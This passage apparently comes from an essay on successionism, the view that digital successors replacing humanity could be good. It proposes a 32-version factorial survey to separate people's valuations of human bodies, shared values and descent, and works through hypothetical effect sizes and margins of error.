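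Neither explanation settles whether replacement would be good, since the causes of a belief don't make it true or false. Kulveit thinks successionism is false, but he deliberately sets that question aside when explaining why it spreads. Shiller's case for replacement depends on the Future Beneficence Principle, not on where our attachment comes from.

Explanations like these do matter when someone has only a feeling to go on. If a person would feel horror at the end of humanity whether or not it was bad, the horror is not evidence that it is bad. The same is true of an engineer's sense that succession is glorious. But people who offer a reason, such as Cohen's case for keeping what exists, are entitled to an answer to it.

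### An experiment with every combination

Researchers could separate most of these influences with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several features. Each participant would read about the Earth today and in 500 years, then score the later world from 0 to 100.

| Feature | One half of the versions | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Present inhabitants | Humans | A digital civilisation with the same values |
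| Bodies of the future inhabitants | Human | Digital |
| Values of the future inhabitants | Ours | Alien |
| Origin of the future inhabitants | They descend from the present ones | They come from distant strangers |
| Name for the future inhabitants | "The later population" | "The heirs" |

Five features with two options each give 2⁵ = 32 versions. In all of them, the present inhabitants live out their lives and agree to what follows, and both populations are conscious, equally large and equally happy. When digital people have human descendants, they raise those descendants from recorded genomes. When humans come from strangers, they evolved on another planet by an enormous coincidence.

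The effect of human bodies would be the average score for human futures minus the average for digital ones. Half of each average comes from worlds where digital people were there first, so any general wish to keep the present kind of inhabitant cancels out. With Anna's figures of b = 20 and s = 10, human futures would score 30 points higher than digital ones when humans were there first and 10 points higher when digital people were. The average of these two gaps is 20, which is b, and half their difference is 10, which is s.

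The design can also detect people like Ben, for whom human bodies add 60 points more when the values are ours than when they are alien. With 3,200 participants, 100 would read each version. If scores typically differed from the average by about 25 points, the margin of error would be about 1.7 points for the effect of bodies and 3.5 points for how much that effect depends on values.

Letting people give equal scores would avoid an objection to Rowland's study. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that his participants could not answer that the real life and the machine life were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference, but a scale would have measured this more directly.

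After checking that participants believed the stipulations, researchers could let half of them reconsider their scores after writing down the best argument against those scores. It would also be worth recruiting a separate group of AI developers, because Schubert and colleagues found a large gap between the public and people devoted to preventing extinction.

Averages could still hide a disagreement. If human futures scored 15 points higher on average, everyone might value human bodies a little, or half the participants might value them at 30 points and the rest at nothing. After giving the first score, each person should therefore rate the other three combinations of bodies and values in random order. The first scores would show how people judge a future on its own, and the later ones would show who resembles Anna and who resembles Ben.
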